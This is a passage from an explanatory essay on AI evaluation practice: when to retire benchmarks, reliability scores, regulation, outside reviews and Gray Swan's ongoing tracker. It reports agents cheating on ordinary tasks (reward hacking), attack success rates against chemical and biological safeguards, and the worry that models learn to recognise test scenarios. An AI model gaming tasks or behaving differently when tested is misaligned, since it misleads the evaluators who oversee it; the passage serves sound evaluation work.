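The width of the interval can give a little extra warning. On version 1.1, the top of METR's interval was about four times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.5 and, by Cotra's figures, more than 12 times the bottom for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. A rule requiring a review when the top exceeded, for example, six times the bottom would have triggered in February 2026, well before the official notice in May. That would still have been too late to start a five-month build, so the start date has to be based on a forecast.

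A review needn't end in retirement. It may only change what people are allowed to conclude from the score.

### What a retired test is still good for

A suite that no longer measures progress can still serve as a regression test. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a model that drops 20 points on an old exam after its developer refreshes the training data. The drop shows that something has gone wrong, almost regardless of the earlier score.

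Old suites are also suitable for measuring reliability, meaning whether an agent can do the same thing every time. Suppose an agent averages 98% on 200 tasks, each run six times (the number of runs METR uses). If it has a 2% chance of failing each task on any run, it will get all six runs right on only 89% of the tasks. For a second agent that always fails the same four tasks and never fails the others, the figure is 98%. Both agents have the same average, but the first can't be fully trusted with any kind of job, while the second can safely do 196.

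For an agent that pays invoices, the repeated score (how often it succeeds on every try) matters most, and measuring it requires easy tasks. METR explains that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. A retired suite has plenty of easy tasks, and years of use will have exposed many of the faulty ones. The team only has to keep running the suite and report the repeated score alongside the average.

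Old results need labels because people keep quoting them. METR's time horizons page is a good model. It keeps the original series next to the current one and puts the 16-hour warning on the graph itself. Its update log records when METR added each model and notes that METR corrected a calculation mistake on 3 March 2026. A result above 16 hours is best reported as "at least 16 hours", with the version of the suite and the harness beside it. If an audit finds faults, the old scores should stay visible with a warning, because anyone trying to understand an earlier release decision will need to see what the developer saw.

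### Who has to test again, and when

The law is clearer about the duty to test than about when to test. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. El Filali and Bedar read Article 17 as an implicit demand for repeatable evaluation, but in their account neither article specifies what an evaluation must contain. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, calls for documented test sets and metrics, but it isn't binding and doesn't define how much testing is enough.

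El Filali and Bedar consider this restraint sensible because detailed rules would soon be obsolete. A law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would by now require companies to report scores on a test that its sponsor has abandoned. But this restraint also lets developers decide when their evidence is too old. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring developers to state in advance what would make them retest, without naming any test.

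*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, a July 2026 Axios article, reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of frontier models. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. He wants the next tests to measure longer attacks and how much effort and money they take.

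Classifying tasks keeps them out of training data, but it may also hide how officials choose and grade them. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's tasks damages it, while publishing its procedure strengthens it. They recommend keeping live tasks in protected pools, with independent governance and transparent procedures. A government could follow that advice by keeping its tasks secret while announcing how often it replaces them and what result would lead it to act.

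AI companies set their own duties in their safety policies, and outside reviewers have trouble keeping up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which is about how long agents' time horizons take to double at current rates.

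Testing before a release is more timely but less thorough. METR had only those ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and it said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. An outside evaluation can therefore happen on schedule without showing whether the company has followed its own rules.

### Continuing measurement

Gray Swan's tracker is an example of testing with no formal end. By early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, keeps their contents private and tests new models on them, while the public contests supply new attacks. The benchmarks have version numbers, each chart shows the date of its measurements, and a public log records changes.

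These are some of the results from November. The first two columns of figures give the chance that a single attack succeeds, and the last gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards | Biological weapons safeguards | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

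Scores on the tracker still differ between developers, but the two OpenAI models already score close to zero on reward hacking, averaged over 25 scenarios. If the next few releases also score around 1%, Gray Swan will need new scenarios. It will also have to find out whether agents have stopped cheating or learned to recognise its existing scenarios.

Even a continuing programme has gaps in its record. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests cover 54 models, while its reward hacking test covers 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Whenever Gray Swan adds or revises a benchmark, it can either retest older models or accept that the new series of results starts later.

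It isn't obvious who should pay for all this. Esposito and Zhang's model offers an explanation for why too few people do. If a valid benchmark is worth V to society and its producer captures only a share α of that, the producer will stop investing when the next dollar would add less than a dollar to αV, even if it would still add more than a dollar to V. Developers, regulators and customers all use good evaluations that someone else has financed. This is a fair case for public money, particularly for dull work that gets no publicity, such as rerunning old models.

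### Stable tests or constant renewal

The reason to leave a test unchanged is to keep its scores comparable over time. Forecasts of when a suite will expire depend on comparable scores over a year or more, and so does any claim that a developer's models are becoming safer. Constant renewal can also make it hard to tell whether scores changed because of the models or the tasks, as when Claude Fable 5 gained ten points between two versions of Terminal-Bench. A developer might even prefer constant renewal because it leaves no series of scores long enough to show a decline.

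But scores near 98% barely distinguish one agent from the next, even when they are perfectly comparable over time. The most important decisions, such as whether to release a model with weaker safeguards, depend on tasks near the limit of what the best agents can do, and those tasks change every few months. A team that can't both renew its tests and keep its scores comparable should renew the tests it uses for release decisions, even if that breaks the trend. Losing the trend makes forecasting harder, but relying on an outdated test can lead the team to release a dangerous model.

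Most teams can use both fixed and changing tasks. They can keep a fixed core of perhaps a hundred tasks and run every model on it under the same conditions to track trends and detect regressions. The rest of the suite can change on a published schedule and inform release decisions. The core will gradually become too easy, so with each new edition of the suite, teams should add a few of the hardest new tasks to the core after running older models on them. For safeguard tests, the core would be a set of old attacks and one older model that every new group of attackers also attacks. Propensity tests should probably have a small core, because a model is more likely to recognise a scenario the longer it stays there.
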